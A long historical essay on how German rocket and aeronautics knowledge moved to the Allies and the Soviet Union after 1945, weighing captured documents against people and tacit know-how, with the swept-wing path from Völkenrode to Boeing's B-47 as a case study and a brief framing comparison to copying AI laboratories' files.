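# German rocket and aviation specialists after 1945: how much of the technology moved with the people, and what that suggests for AI

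## What the Allies took from Germany after 1945

When the war in Europe ended in May 1945, Germany was ahead of the Allies in rocketry and parts of aeronautics, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all wanted its technology and expertise. Their teams copied or carried off papers and shipped home missiles, engines and test equipment. They also took several thousand "specialists" into their own service, a term that covered scientists, engineers, technicians and skilled workers. The American recruitment programme began as Operation Overcast and was soon renamed Operation Paperclip. The Soviet Union deported most of its German specialists in one night in October 1946, in what historians call Operation Osoaviakhim.

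By the end of 1947 the United States and the Soviet Union had both launched German-designed ballistic missiles from their own soil. Historians have argued for decades about whether the captured papers and rockets would have been enough without the German specialists. The same question now comes up about AI, because a thief might copy a laboratory's files in an afternoon and still be unable to do what its researchers do.

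### What Germany had

The V-2, which its engineers called the A-4, was a ballistic missile weighing about 13 tonnes. Wernher von Braun's team developed it at Peenemünde, an army research centre on the Baltic coast, and German troops fired it at London and Antwerp from September 1944. Its engine gave about 25 tonnes of thrust, while the largest Allied liquid-fuel engines gave about 1.5. It was poor value as a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip* (2007) reports that all the V-2s together delivered less explosive than a single Allied bombing raid. But no defence could stop a V-2 in flight, and no other country had a rocket near its size.

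Germany was also mass-producing turbojets, gas-turbine engines that drive an aircraft by their exhaust. These engines powered the Me 262, the first jet fighter to see combat. Britain had jet engines and a jet fighter by 1944, so Germany's lead in jets was much narrower than its lead in rockets.

The Allies did not know how far behind they were in aerodynamics until they reached Germany. On 13 April 1945 Colonel Donald Putt of the US Army Air Forces reached a research centre at Völkenrode, near Braunschweig, that American intelligence had never detected. Its almost 80 buildings, including seven wind tunnels, were under a layer of earth with trees growing on top. Engineers there and elsewhere in Germany had been studying flight near the speed of sound and had worked out the effects of sweeping wings backwards.

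### Papers, hardware and people

Allied intelligence units began collecting papers before the fighting stopped. *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann 2023) counts more than 3,000 reports that these units wrote on German institutes and firms between 1944 and 1947, including the names of key staff. Some of what they found was easy to pass on. On 10 May 1945, George Schairer, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, wrote to a colleague from Völkenrode that sweepback has a large effect on a wing's critical Mach number. This is the flight speed, as a fraction of the speed of sound, at which the air flowing over the wing first becomes supersonic. Schairer explained the reason for the effect in a few sentences and asked the colleague to copy the pages to six rival manufacturers.

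Hardware was harder to move. American troops held the area around Nordhausen, where the underground Mittelwerk factory assembled V-2s, but the area was due to pass to the Soviet Union that summer. The US Army sent the first trainload on 22 May 1945, and within nine days it had enough material for about 100 missiles on its way to Antwerp. Another American group collected the latest German aircraft and sent them to Ohio for testing. Völkenrode lay in the area that Britain was to occupy, so Putt removed the most important papers and equipment without waiting for permission and flew them out in worn-out bombers, which annoyed the British.

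The Soviet Union dismantled German plants too, under a decree of September 1946, and wasted much of what it took. NII-88, the new Soviet rocket institute, occupied a half-abandoned artillery factory at Podlipki, outside Moscow, with nowhere to store its deliveries and no tables in its design offices. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*, equipment from Nordhausen lay in the snow beside the railway and turned to scrap, while drawings were lost on the journey or ended up with rival ministries.

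The victors differed most in what they did with people. Britain held the leading German nuclear physicists for a time at Farm Hall, an English country house, to keep them out of Soviet reach. France took on several experts in jet propulsion. The United States got von Braun and the core of his team. According to the historian Christoph Mick in *Serving Two Dictators*, the Western powers brought over only a few hundred specialists each and preferred to transfer technology through documents, while the Soviet programme relied much more on the Germans themselves. *Stealing Nazi Science*, a talk for American physicists, treats Paperclip, the famous part of the Western effort, as one small piece of a much larger set of programmes, some run jointly by the Allies and others in competition.

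### How many people

Published totals for Paperclip range from about 640 to 1,600. Hagmann gives a figure of 642 specialists who entered the United States under Paperclip and related programmes between May 1945 and December 1952, including a few who were neither German nor Austrian. The total of about 1,600 runs to the end of the 1950s, by which time the programme had changed its name twice more.

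The archival figures also differ. According to the US National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)*, the surviving case files cover over 1,500 people whom the programmes brought to the United States. Hagmann says the same files, held in 186 boxes, contain about 1,700 records, and warns that some concern people who never left Europe. He also cites an estimate by Michael Neufeld, a historian of the German rocket programme, of about 900 specialists from Germany and Austria.

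The lowest figure is the most useful for comparison with the number of specialists the Soviets took in 1946, because the higher figures include later recruits such as Gernot Winkler. Winkler, an Austrian astrophysicist, was working at a distillery when the Americans hired him in 1956. He became a distinguished expert on atomic clocks, but his hiring hardly counts as a transfer of German wartime technology.

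Mick counts around 3,000 experts who went to the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1947, some 2,300 of them on a single night in October 1946. Counts broken down by receiving ministry give a slightly higher figure for that night, about 2,550 specialists, along with some 4,000 relatives. More than half of these specialists, 1,385, went to the Ministry of Aviation Industry, so the operation was mainly about aircraft and aircraft engines.

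Sources disagree on how many were rocket specialists. The Soviet target list included 500, all bound for the Ministry of Armaments. RussianSpaceWeb, citing Russian data, reports that 177 came, including 24 with doctorates and 27 workers. Other accounts put the number as high as about 300. Part of the disagreement is probably because the Ministry of Armaments also took optics and glass specialists from Jena, so counting its whole intake as rocket engineers gives too high a number. Counting only the 136 Germans employed at NII-88 leaves out the separate groups that worked on engines and guidance at other institutes.

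The US Army signed up 127 German rocket specialists in its first round of contracts in 1945. The American and Soviet rocket groups were therefore roughly similar in size, even though the Soviet Union took about four times as many specialists overall as the United States had admitted by 1952. But most of Peenemünde's senior engineers were in the American group.

### The night of 22 October 1946

At first the Soviet Union had its German specialists work in Germany. By mid-1946 more than 6,000 of them were restoring V-2 production in and around Bleicherode, near Nordhausen. Their leader was Helmut Gröttrup, a Peenemünde engineer who had not gone west with von Braun. Soviet engineers worked beside the Germans and learned from them. Many of the Germans had joined voluntarily, for food and a salary, and Soviet officers had assured them that nobody would send them to Russia.

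The arrangement worried Soviet officials. In May 1946 A. G. Mrykin, an officer in the artillery directorate, complained to Ivan Serov, the head of the Soviet secret police in Germany, that too many Germans were taking part and that they could see plans for later missiles as well as the current one. Western intelligence could watch the work. The work was also rebuilding Germany's capacity to make arms, which the Soviet Union wanted least of all, and it broke Allied agreements that Moscow had signed.

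A decree of April 1946 had already ordered the aviation ministry to move 1,400 engineers and workers. Serov planned to take specialists from every industry at once, across the whole Soviet zone, so that nobody could hear of it and flee. In the early hours of 22 October, about 2,500 police officers, accompanied by soldiers, went to the specialists' homes and told them to pack. In Dessau, where the aircraft firm Junkers had its works, the authorities had shut down the telephones. Soldiers carried out the furniture and drove it to the stations, where ninety-two trains were waiting.

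Gröttrup's wife Irmgard recalled that she tried to slip out by the back door to be alone for a moment and was stopped at gunpoint. Wives could stay behind if their husbands did not insist that they come, and a few did. The Gröttrups' train took more than a day to leave Bleicherode and reached Moscow on 28 October. On the way, Gröttrup wrote a formal protest. Soviet officials handed it back to him in December, saying that their country had a legal right to deport Germans for its reconstruction and warning that he could be sent to the Urals if he did not cooperate.

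The specialists' material conditions were good by Soviet standards. Once NII-88 had fixed its salaries, Gröttrup earned 8,500 roubles a month, against 6,000 for Sergei Korolev, the institute's chief missile designer, and around 1,000 for an average Russian engineer. His family had a six-room villa, at least at first. But the specialists could not leave, and nobody told them when they would be able to. Mick reports that they regarded the deportation as a breach of contract and that only a minority had been willing to go to the Soviet Union, even for a limited time.

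The Americans offered initial one-year contracts, which people could turn down. Some did, saying they wanted to rebuild research in Germany. Most of those who accepted arrived without a valid visa and remained in military custody. They needed an escort to leave the base, and investigators read their letters. Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer, went to work for the US Army Signal Corps in 1947. In May 1949 an officer took him across the bridge at Niagara Falls into Canada so that he could walk back in with the right papers and become a legal resident.

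The Americans brought specialists to the United States under contract, but inside Germany they also moved people by order, which was closer to the Soviet deportations. Before American troops handed Saxony and Thuringia to the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945, they ordered technical people there to report with their families and whatever baggage they could carry, to be moved west. By 1947 they had moved about 1,800 technicians and scientists and 3,700 relatives. The Army settled many of them in villages with no laboratories or work.

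### Exploitation and denial

The American programme had two aims, and its treatment of the evacuees makes little sense if using their knowledge was the only one. Officials called that aim "exploitation". The other was "denial", which meant keeping the knowledge from a rival, above all the Soviet Union, and it became the stronger aim as relations with Moscow worsened. The programme's director, Ellis (1951), described it to the Central Intelligence Agency in *Roster of Specialists Brought to the United States under the Paperclip Program* as one for the "employment and denial" of eminent German and Austrian scientists.

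Denial could also extend to scientists outside weapons work. Hagmann reproduces a secret American memorandum of 1949 listing Austrians whose return home officials wanted to prevent "at all costs", because Vienna lay in the middle of the Soviet zone. The list includes the physicists Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, none of whom had worked for the German war effort.

A specialist could arrive without a job waiting for her. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist internationally known for her work on radium, came to New York in June 1953. Most of the government laboratories the programme approached showed no interest in her or expected trouble over her security clearance. The agency in charge wrote to more than 20 large companies, and she started work at Monsanto more than six months later. A tally of recruits counts her the same as a designer of rocket engines.

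The number of specialists a country recruited therefore does not measure the value of what they knew. A country trying to deny expertise to a rival would recruit anyone the rival might gain from, even if it had no work for him. Recruitment figures do not distinguish these specialists from those recruited for their knowledge; only the work each person went on to do can show the difference. The policy of denial shows that American officials believed knowledge moved with people, but it is not evidence that they were right.

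Soviet officials also had mixed motives. They moved the German specialists east to get their help, to hide Soviet missile work from the West, and to stop Germany from rebuilding an arms industry. The scale of the deportation therefore doesn't show how much Soviet engineers thought they still had to learn.

### Forced labour, and what the recruiters overlooked

Concentration-camp prisoners built the V-2. After British bombers hit Peenemünde in 1943, the German authorities moved production underground to Mittelwerk, and the SS supplied labour from Dora, which began as a subcamp of Buchenwald. Thousands of prisoners died there of exhaustion or were killed by guards. The leading rocket engineers visited the tunnels regularly and saw the conditions. Mick cites research showing that Walter Dornberger, the army officer in charge of the rocket programme, and Arthur Rudolph, a senior member of von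 Braun's team, had expressly asked for prisoners. After the war the engineers denied responsibility. When the Soviet rocket engineer Boris Chertok asked Irmgard Gröttrup how her husband's colleagues had lived with it, she told him that most of them had known little.

American officials checked recruits' criminal records and membership of Nazi organisations, and interviewed people the recruits named. But membership of the Nazi Party did not disqualify anyone, and officials did not always wait for a denazification verdict. Ziegler left for the United States while a German court was still hearing his case, and the court closed it because he was not there.

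The National Archives files contain worse examples. Georg Rickhey, an official at the Nordhausen factory, arrived in 1946 and went back the following year to face a US military tribunal, which acquitted him of war crimes. Walter Schreiber, who had been instrumental in medical experiments on camp inmates, left for Argentina in 1952 after a newspaper column exposed him. Rudolph stayed until 1984, when the Department of Justice discovered his part in the persecution of prisoners at Nordhausen. *Operation Paperclip* (Watkins, 2014), a review of Annie Jacobsen's book of that name, describes Kurt Debus as an ardent Nazi. He rose to head the launch centre at Cape Canaveral. The National Archives files include no dossier on von Braun because no agency ever handed one over.

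The Soviet authorities were no stricter about the specialists' politics. Officials labelled many of the Germans fascists in their reports, and some specialists at one arms-ministry factory celebrated Hitler's birthday in April 1948. But the industrial ministries wanted research results and mostly ignored the politics. Recruiters on both sides tolerated a great deal to get these people, which shows how much they expected from them.

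### Know-how and tacit knowledge

Officials and firms in the 1940s called what they expected "know-how", meaning the practical skill that reports and patents leave out. The term is central to *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, the historian Douglas O'Reagan's dissertation comparing the American, British and French efforts to exploit German science (O'Reagan, 2014). The later and more exact term is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down, or cannot fully write down.

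Some knowledge is missing from written instructions only because nobody included it, while other knowledge is hard to learn from any written description. A baker's recipe might give the flour, water, time and temperature but omit that her oven runs hot at the back, so she turns the loaves halfway through. One more line would fix that. She also knows by the feel of the dough when to stop kneading. Even if she tries to describe the feel, a beginner who reads her description will still get it wrong for the first dozen loaves. The beginner needs to stand beside her for a few mornings or spoil a lot of dough alone.

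Some of what a German engineer knew could be explained, such as which valve had failed on the test stand or why a drawing showed a dimension that looked like a mistake. An interrogator who knew enough to ask could get this on paper in a day, and then the engineer could go home. If what mattered was skill gained through practice, interrogation could not have captured it, and the receiving country had to keep the Germans working or learn from its own failures. A country with experienced rocket or engine builders might have learned quickly, but one without them might never have learned enough.

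So the disagreement is about what capable engineers would still have lacked if they had the reports, the drawings and a stock of V-2s to take apart and fire. It is also about how long they would have needed Germans on site to supply what was missing.

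## The view that documents were not enough without people

In a 1948 interview, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said, "The best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person." O'Reagan quotes the remark in a summary of his 2019 book, *Taking Nazi Technology*, because he thinks the Allies repeatedly found this to be true in Germany. They had complete control of the country, and their investigators could walk into a factory, copy its papers and have an engineer jailed if he refused to talk. Even so, by O'Reagan's account, the papers they took home were not enough, and they had to work closely with Germans for a long time to acquire a technology.

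He compares this with a case from physics. Feynman diagrams are sketches that help physicists organise long calculations about particles. The journals were full of them after the war, but the historian David Kaiser found that physicists almost always had to learn to use them in person, from someone who had also learned in person, rather than from articles.

O'Reagan draws most of his German evidence from civil industry, such as rayon, dyes and machine tools. Britain and the United States tried to transfer these technologies through documents, on a very large scale, and their officials recorded the effort in detail.

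### How the document programmes worked

During the war a joint British and American committee, the Combined Intelligence Objectives Sub-committee (CIOS), listed the German sites worth seizing. Units called T-Forces, which included engineers and translators as well as soldiers, secured them as the armies advanced. When the joint command broke up in the summer of 1945, Britain continued with the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-committee (BIOS), which answered to the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for industry. The Americans continued with the Field Information Agency, Technical (FIAT). By then both governments wanted civil technology as well as weapons, and their targets ranged from wind tunnels to butter-making machinery.

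Officials in Washington asked firms and trade associations which German plants were worth visiting, then recruited engineers from industry to go. An American investigator usually spent two or three months on the trip, in uniform and with a nominal rank equivalent to colonel. He could question managers and technicians, copy any document and mark machines for removal as reparations. When he got home he had to write a report, which the Department of Commerce published and sold. In August 1945 President Truman signed an order making it government policy to release enemy industrial information promptly and to everyone.

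The British system was similar, but its organisers took more care with the reports. They put engineers from competing firms in the same team, so that each would notice if another left something out. They also sent copies to libraries in industrial cities. The Soviet embassy regularly bought reports from both countries, at a cost that the head of FIAT estimated at $400,000 a year.

Investigators also selected papers for microfilming, and a visit to one company, Degussa, produced about 110,000 pages. O'Reagan writes in his summary that the American programme screened about 3 billion pages, but in his dissertation that number is only an estimate of how many it would need to screen. After surveying 67 plants, FIAT calculated that it would have to look through 3 billion pages to select 33 million, which would take about eleven years. The Allies set out to film much less. In late 1946 the Americans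 were about halfway towards a total of roughly 7.8 million frames, and the British were planning for about 5 million.

### What the buyers said

Some buyers were pleased with the reports. Goodyear, the tyre company, told officials that one report would save it at least $20,000 in research, and another manufacturer estimated his saving from a single report at $140,000.

British firms that wanted to set up a German process had more complaints. Courtaulds, a textile and chemical company, had already sent a team to inspect the works of IG Farben, the German chemical giant. In May 1946 it asked to return to the IG Farben plant at Dormagen because it wanted to build a new plant and said that only the Dormagen technicians could supply the information it still needed.

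In October 1946 the Association of British Chemical Manufacturers told BIOS that its members had not gone to so much trouble "merely to produce a row of reports on the shelf". It said that much of the know-how was impossible to put into words, and that a visit to the German plant would spare a firm most of the usual trial and error.

American firms had the same difficulty. The general manager of the National Machine Tool Builders' Association noticed that engineers came out of Germany with a lot to report but struggled to express it, so he suggested sending an advertising copywriter to London to help. The Good-All Electric Manufacturing Company was not very impressed by what it had read about German machines, but it wanted its mechanics to see them because a mechanic can often work out how to make something by looking it over, and photographs are a poor substitute.

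The British reports were about as good as such reports could be, so poor reporting is unlikely to explain why they were not enough. Engineers from the same trade wrote them after visiting the plants and questioning the people who ran them. John Green, who ran the American publishing effort, admitted that he envied the British reports. Yet the officials who produced them came to agree with the critics. A Board of Trade paper of October 1946 called the information in BIOS reports quite insufficient for a new user to set up and operate a process, "particularly those with limited research facilities". That qualification suggests that a firm with a good laboratory might have got further.

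### From whole industries to single firms

If the critics were right, it was hard for the British government to share German expertise fairly among firms. It could print a report for every firm in an industry, but a German technician could work for only one firm at a time, and a British engineer who spent a month in a German factory took what he learned back to his own employer.

In August 1945 the Board of Trade proposed letting individual firms take on German experts, since in many cases there was no other way to get full value from them. The Foreign Secretary objected that any knowledge the state acquired belonged to the public. His view prevailed, and officials decided that German recruits should go, whenever possible, to government research establishments and to research associations that served whole industries.

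By July 1946 firms were pressing to make follow-up visits of their own. At a meeting that month, one officer said that Britain would be abusing its position as occupier if it helped single companies. But those present generally agreed that the existing system was not much fairer, because the firms whose engineers joined a team already got nearly all the benefit. They approved the individual visits, provided that someone arranged to pay the German firms, which had not offered their trade secrets for sale.

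Some soldiers disliked the new arrangement. Decades later, a T-Force officer recalled that a textile manufacturer named Muschamp had come to Germany as an investigator and told the unit to ship machine tools to his own company. The officer refused, because T-Force served the public and could send goods only to government agencies. Two days later he received instructions from London to address the tools to the Ministry of Supply, care of HL Muschamp Ltd. O'Reagan could not confirm the story from the archives but finds it plausible.

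The change also had a diplomatic drawback. Britain and the United States had agreed to exchange reports, which British officials hoped would bring the two countries closer, but they could not exchange what an engineer had learned by watching. In March 1947 *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, claimed that BIOS reports were valueless because they left out too much. The British answered that the Soviet embassy kept buying them, although British officials had privately made much the same criticism as *Pravda*. The French, who doubted that a scientist was much use away from his own laboratory, put students into German laboratories and factories instead. According to a summary of an interview with O'Reagan by the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (2021), the French learned more that way than the British and Americans did from reports.

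The best evidence for O'Reagan's view is that British officials changed their policy after manufacturers complained, even though this meant compromising a principle they had defended and harming an alliance they valued. The evidence is weaker because the firms had something to gain from complaining. A private visit gave a company an advantage over its rivals, and a company could get one by saying that the report was not enough.

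### The Darwin Panel

The Darwin Panel, a committee chaired by Sir Charles Darwin, a descendant of the naturalist, was responsible for the British scheme to bring German experts into civil industry. At its first formal meeting, in December 1945, Darwin said that it was far better to employ Germans in industry than to interrogate them, because a firm could draw on their full experience and criticism only by employing them. He also wanted them in Britain for reasons of control. People who had worked in a German factory would still know how to build another after the Allies dismantled it.

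The panel's members worried that the Americans were making better offers. They argued over whether to tell the Americans which Germans the panel wanted, and voted six to four to do so, with the trade departments opposed.

Too few Germans came under the scheme to test Darwin's claim by comparing firms that received a German with firms that received only the reports. In his study of the British programme, the historian Carl Glatt counts 93 in the chemical industry, including four in dyestuffs, one of Britain's most important exports. The car industry received eight. Glatt concludes that trade unions and their political allies kept Germans off the shop floors where their skills would have been most useful. Defence work seems to have gained the most. The panel's record therefore shows what officials believed about know-how but provides very little evidence of whether they were right.

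### Why the reports disappointed

A report may have been useless because it left out know-how, because the Germans had little to teach, or because nobody read it properly. O'Reagan found evidence of all three. *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, Cassidy's (2019) review of O'Reagan's book, lists among the book's conclusions that much of the technology was already known, that many American microfilm reels lay unread because they had no index, and that many of the scientists whom the Allies moved had too little to do. Missing documents could also be the obstacle. Cassidy adds that the Soviet Union never put up many of the buildings it had carried off, because it lacked the blueprints.

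The microfilm is the clearest example of neglect. A reel might hold a thousand pages in German, labelled only with the name of an industry. Customers waited more than a year for their orders, and one trade journal joked that the documents would at least be ready for historians two generations later. The American Petroleum Institute alone had a hundred reels that needed translating. When the oil embargo of the 1970s revived interest in making fuel from coal, researchers went back to the captured papers and found a great many untranslated and largely untouched. Since hardly anyone had tried to use these papers, we can't judge from them whether know-how was needed too.

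Even finding a document in the files depended on know-how. When the British asked for a particular document, the Americans often could not find it. Green relied on Dorothy Gordon, a member of his staff who had built up the department from the start and knew the history of almost every report.

Other cases suggest there was nothing worth taking. American specialists who inspected Germany's synthetic-rubber plants concluded that American processes were better in many respects. A survey of German aircraft factories found that the sheet-metal work was well below American standards and that some machine tools were copies of an American lathe. An investigator from a chain manufacturer said he had found nothing his industry could adopt without changes. These investigators had visited the plants and could question the staff, so missing know-how is a poor explanation for their disappointment.

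Courtaulds is the best example for this view. The company can't have thought the German process inferior, because it built a plant for it, and it had made the effort to send a team, but it still needed the technicians. The historian Ian Turner, who thinks British attempts to exploit German industry mostly failed, counts Courtaulds' acquisition of German rayon technology among the successes.

The knowledge missing in the Courtaulds case may not have been tacit. Its engineers may have started drawing up plans at home and found they had questions they had not thought to ask. A second visit would have answered those, without anyone having to hire a German or train beside one. We cannot tell from the word "know-how" which kind of knowledge was missing, because people in the 1940s used it loosely. The chemical manufacturers meant something that could not be written down. Some American officials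 just meant details, and one investigator used it for design data on swept wings.

The writers may have left some things out of the reports on purpose. A British official noted in October 1946 that reports written by industry were of little value to firms that had not taken part in the visit. Tacit knowledge would explain that, but so would deliberate omission, since the writers were describing valuable processes to their competitors. Derek Wood, the head of BIOS, boasted that mixed teams had done much to prevent people from concealing the really interesting topics, so he evidently thought they were tempted to. The American programme had less control over its investigators, and many of them wrote a few unhelpful lines or never sent in a report.

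Some evidence also suggests that written material was enough for certain purposes. The American Smelting and Refining Company developed a product by a method unrelated to the German one, but said that the German example had given it the confidence to start. It thought this was the most common benefit of the investigations, and a firm could learn that something was possible without a German technician. Earl Coleman, who founded a business translating captured documents, found that demand for the German ones soon disappeared. He thought this was because American companies had already acquired the know-how in them. He may have been wrong, but he was in a good position to see what firms still wanted to read.

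### The myth of German superiority

O'Reagan devotes a chapter to the possibility that the Germans had little to teach. He argues that the Allies sought German technology because of Germany's reputation. German chemical companies had dominated world markets before the First World War, and ambitious American students had trained in German laboratories. German scientists won more Nobel Prizes than those of any other country until well after 1945. The rapid defeat of France in 1940 seemed to confirm that Germany was ahead, and Nazi propaganda about wonder weapons added to the impression.

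By then Germany's reputation for technical superiority was out of date in most fields. American chemical firms had been catching up since the 1910s. German industrialists had been touring American factories for decades to learn how they worked, and the Nazis had driven many of the country's best scientists abroad. American investigators arrived expecting marvels and were often surprised to find themselves ahead. In March 1946 the *Christian Science Monitor* reported that members of the Society of Automotive Engineers had heard at meetings that German vehicles were generally inferior to American ones. The newspaper concluded that American engineers could drop their old feelings of inferiority. O'Reagan thinks this new confidence was the most important thing the American investigators brought home.

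O'Reagan supports the argument by comparing Germany with Japan. The United States did not have to share the occupation of Japan with other powers and could have searched its factories just as thoroughly, but officials decided that a large programme there would not justify the expense. He argues that if they had only wanted the occasional useful process that any industrial country might have, they would have kept the German programme small too.

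Even impressive German technology was not always worth copying. IG Farben had learned to make motor fuel from coal, which made sense in a country that had plenty of coal and might be cut off from foreign oil, but much less sense in the postwar United States.

The historian John Gimbel disputed the view that the gains were small. In *Science, Technology, and Reparations* (1990) he argued that what the Americans and British took was worth close to the $10 billion that the Soviet Union had claimed. O'Reagan concedes that American companies had reasons to play down what they found. Machine-tool makers, for instance, were happy to study German machines but did not want museums to display them, in case the public decided that American ones were not as good. He accepts that pride and rivalry may have influenced some of the complaints, but he finds disappointment in too many trades and journals for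 that to be the main reason. He also objects to counting what German firms had spent on research as an American gain, because a company gains nothing from a copied document until someone understands it and puts it to use.

O'Reagan argues that reports failed because they could not capture know-how, but also that there was often little in Germany worth capturing. The second claim weakens the evidence for the first, because a report that disappointed when there was little to capture does not show that know-how was missing from it.

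The difference between American and British complaints gives this view some support. Americans complained more often about the technology, while the British complained more about the method of collecting it. British officials hoped to build whole export industries from German processes, whereas many American firms wanted to improve processes they already ran. That pattern makes sense if a firm needs people most when it is starting something new.

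O'Reagan considers it beyond dispute that Germany's advances in aerospace were important. The armed forces that wanted this technology also had a much stronger reason to study what they took than a chain manufacturer did. If captured papers on rockets and high-speed aircraft were not enough, missing know-how is therefore a more likely explanation than it is for machine tools.

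## The view that a competent receiver could work from papers and hardware

In high-speed aerodynamics, captured papers were sometimes enough. American and Soviet engineers studied German wind-tunnel reports on swept wings in 1945, and within a few years both countries were flying swept-wing jets. The Germans who had made the measurements did little more than answer questions.

Engineers who already work on a problem may be able to use other people's results without hiring them, as researchers do when they read journals. They may also be able to learn from a machine by testing it and taking it apart. This view is compatible with what British manufacturers said about the reports, since those firms were trying to set up processes they had never run.

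### Why a swept wing can fly faster

Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it can become supersonic before the aircraft does. Shock waves then form above the wing, drag rises steeply, the wing loses lift and the pilot may lose control. NASA's *A Wartime Necessity* (2024), a history of aeronautical research in the Second World War, describes a crash of this kind in March 1943, when a Soviet rocket-powered fighter pitched nose-down during a fast, low run and hit the ground.

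Sweeping the wings back delays the trouble. Air meets a swept wing at an angle, so engineers split its velocity into a component perpendicular to the leading edge and a component along the wing. Only the perpendicular component has to pass over the wing's curved surface. The other makes no difference if we ignore friction, just as a long, smooth rod pushes no air aside when it slides in the direction of its own length. The rule is:

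perpendicular speed = flight speed × cosine of the sweep angle

Boeing chose a sweep of 35 degrees for its first swept-wing bomber. At Mach 0.85, the component of the airflow perpendicular to that wing is 0.85 × cos 35°, or about Mach 0.70. So if a straight wing developed compressibility problems at Mach 0.70, the same wing swept back 35 degrees would develop them at about Mach 0.85. At 45 degrees the limit would be about Mach 0.99.

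A real wing gains less than this, because the rule holds exactly only for an infinitely long wing. The air follows a more complicated path near the fuselage and the wingtips. Jones's *Wing Plan Forms for High-Speed Flight*, an American report of June 1945, gives the theory in five pages and says that the flow near the middle of the wing needs more study.

### An idea the Americans had forgotten

The Allies could have had the swept wing ten years earlier. Adolf Busemann, a German aerodynamicist, presented the theory in 1935 at the Volta Congress, an international conference on high-speed flight in Italy, and published it in a German journal the same year. Three Americans attended, including Theodore von Kármán, one of the world's leading aerodynamicists. At a dinner afterwards, an Italian colleague sketched an aeroplane with swept wings and a swept propeller and labelled it "the airplane of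 the future". Jones's *Adolf Busemann 1901-1986* reports that five of the dinner guests met Busemann again in 1945, and that all of them remembered the sketch but had forgotten about swept wings.

Busemann's paper dealt only with speeds well above that of sound, which no aircraft of 1935 could approach. By 1945 jets and rockets had made the problem urgent, and Robert T. Jones solved it again without knowing about Busemann's work. Jones, who had left university after a year, worked at the Langley laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government's aeronautical research body.

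*Engineer in Charge*, NASA's history of Langley (NASA, 2023), describes how Jones arrived at the idea. In August 1944 a manufacturer showed him a design for a dart-shaped missile. Jones worked out a theory of lift for very narrow triangular wings, decided it was too crude to interest anyone and put it in a drawer. Early in 1945, while working on the equations for supersonic flow, he noticed that they gave the same simple formulas, which meant that the speed of sound should have little effect on a very narrow wing. Looking for a physical reason, he remembered a 1924 paper in which his former teacher, Max Munk, said that only the perpendicular component of velocity creates lift. Munk had been writing about stability at low speeds, but Jones saw that the same principle explained his result and would apply to wider wings too.

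On 5 March 1945 Jones asked Langley's chief of research to approve tests. The laboratory's editorial committee then objected to his written report. Its chairman, Theodore Theodorsen, did not believe that air could flow in a subsonic pattern over a wing travelling faster than sound. He called the idea "a snare and a delusion" and told Jones to replace the "hocus-pocus" with "real mathematics". Vincenti writes in *Robert Thomas Jones*, a memoir of his former colleague, that NACA held up publication until experiments showed much less drag on wings swept at 45 degrees. Jones later said that a swept wing's drag at the speed of sound was as little as a tenth of a straight wing's.

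Theodorsen could question Jones in person whenever he liked, but it took measurements to settle the matter. In the spring of 1945, American engineers lacked data, and the Germans had plenty of it.

### From Völkenrode to Boeing

George Schairer of Boeing was on loan to a group of scientists whom von Kármán took to Germany for the US Army Air Forces. He had heard about sweepback shortly before he left, and Jones's proposal was one of the main topics discussed on the 26-hour flight. At Völkenrode the group found many unpublished wind-tunnel measurements on swept wings. Schairer's letter home of 10 May included a calculation for a wing with 29 degrees of sweep.

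The letter reached Boeing while the company was competing to build a jet bomber that could exceed 500 miles an hour. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Swept Wings and the B-47 Bomber* describes Boeing's first design as little more than an existing bomber with jet engines. The wings were straight, and the engineers were already moving the engines around to reduce drag. They began modifying their wind-tunnel model almost immediately after reading the letter, and settled on a wing sweep of 35 degrees with only limited data.

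Boeing could test the idea so quickly because it had the only privately owned high-speed wind tunnel in the United States. According to Aviation Week's *Check 6 Revisits*, other manufacturers had to use university tunnels and sometimes waited months. Boeing's test pilot Eddie Allen had persuaded the company to spend a million dollars on the tunnel in 1939, when it was short of money, and the company had brought in von Kármán to help.

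Boeing learned from the German data what shape of wing to try, but it still had to design most of the bomber. In October 1945 the Air Force rejected the first swept-wing version because its engines sat too close to the fuselage and might start a fire. Boeing then hung the engines below the wings in pods on thin struts, which avoided the fire risk and the extra drag. The pods were too thin to hold the landing gear, so the designers put the wheels one behind the other under the fuselage, like a bicycle's. The aircraft, by then called the B-47, first flew in December 1947. Boeing and other manufacturers eventually built more than 2,000, and most large jets since have had a similar layout.

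Busemann's part in this was small. When von Kármán's group interviewed him in Germany, he reminded them of the paper they had heard ten years earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our German Scientists* (2016) cites the writer Wolfgang Samuel's claim that this conversation convinced Schairer that the idea was sound. If so, Busemann did contribute in person, but only through one interview. He started work at Langley in May 1947, almost a year after Boeing began building the prototypes.

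Schairer mattered more. AIAA (2024), the professional body for American aerospace engineers, credits his "persistent championship" of the swept wing with leading to the B-47. He had to persist because, until the flight tests of 1948, few people at Boeing or in the Air Force expected the aircraft to be more than an experiment. Warner (2011), in *George S. Schairer 1913-2004*, repeats a colleague's opinion that Boeing's postwar history would not have happened without him. So the idea did travel with a person, but he was an American who needed only a few weeks in Germany.

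Other companies used the data too. AirlineRatings, an aviation website, calls it a myth that secret German wing designs gave Boeing an advantage over its rival Douglas. The site's writer saw more than ten five-drawer cabinets of German aerodynamic data in Douglas's archives, and Douglas built several swept-wing fighters in the late 1940s.

The B-47 is still a fairly easy test for this view, because the Americans had nearly worked out sweepback already. NACA circulated Jones's theory in restricted reports later in 1945, so Boeing would probably have learned about it within months anyway. The German measurements mostly added confidence, which the American Smelting and Refining Company also said it had gained from a German example.

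### The captured reports in Moscow

The Soviet Union did not have Busemann, but its main aerodynamics institute, TsAGI, had a wind tunnel for speeds near the speed of sound. S. A. Khristianovich, one of the institute's leading scientists, had already published work on how air flows past a wing at those speeds.

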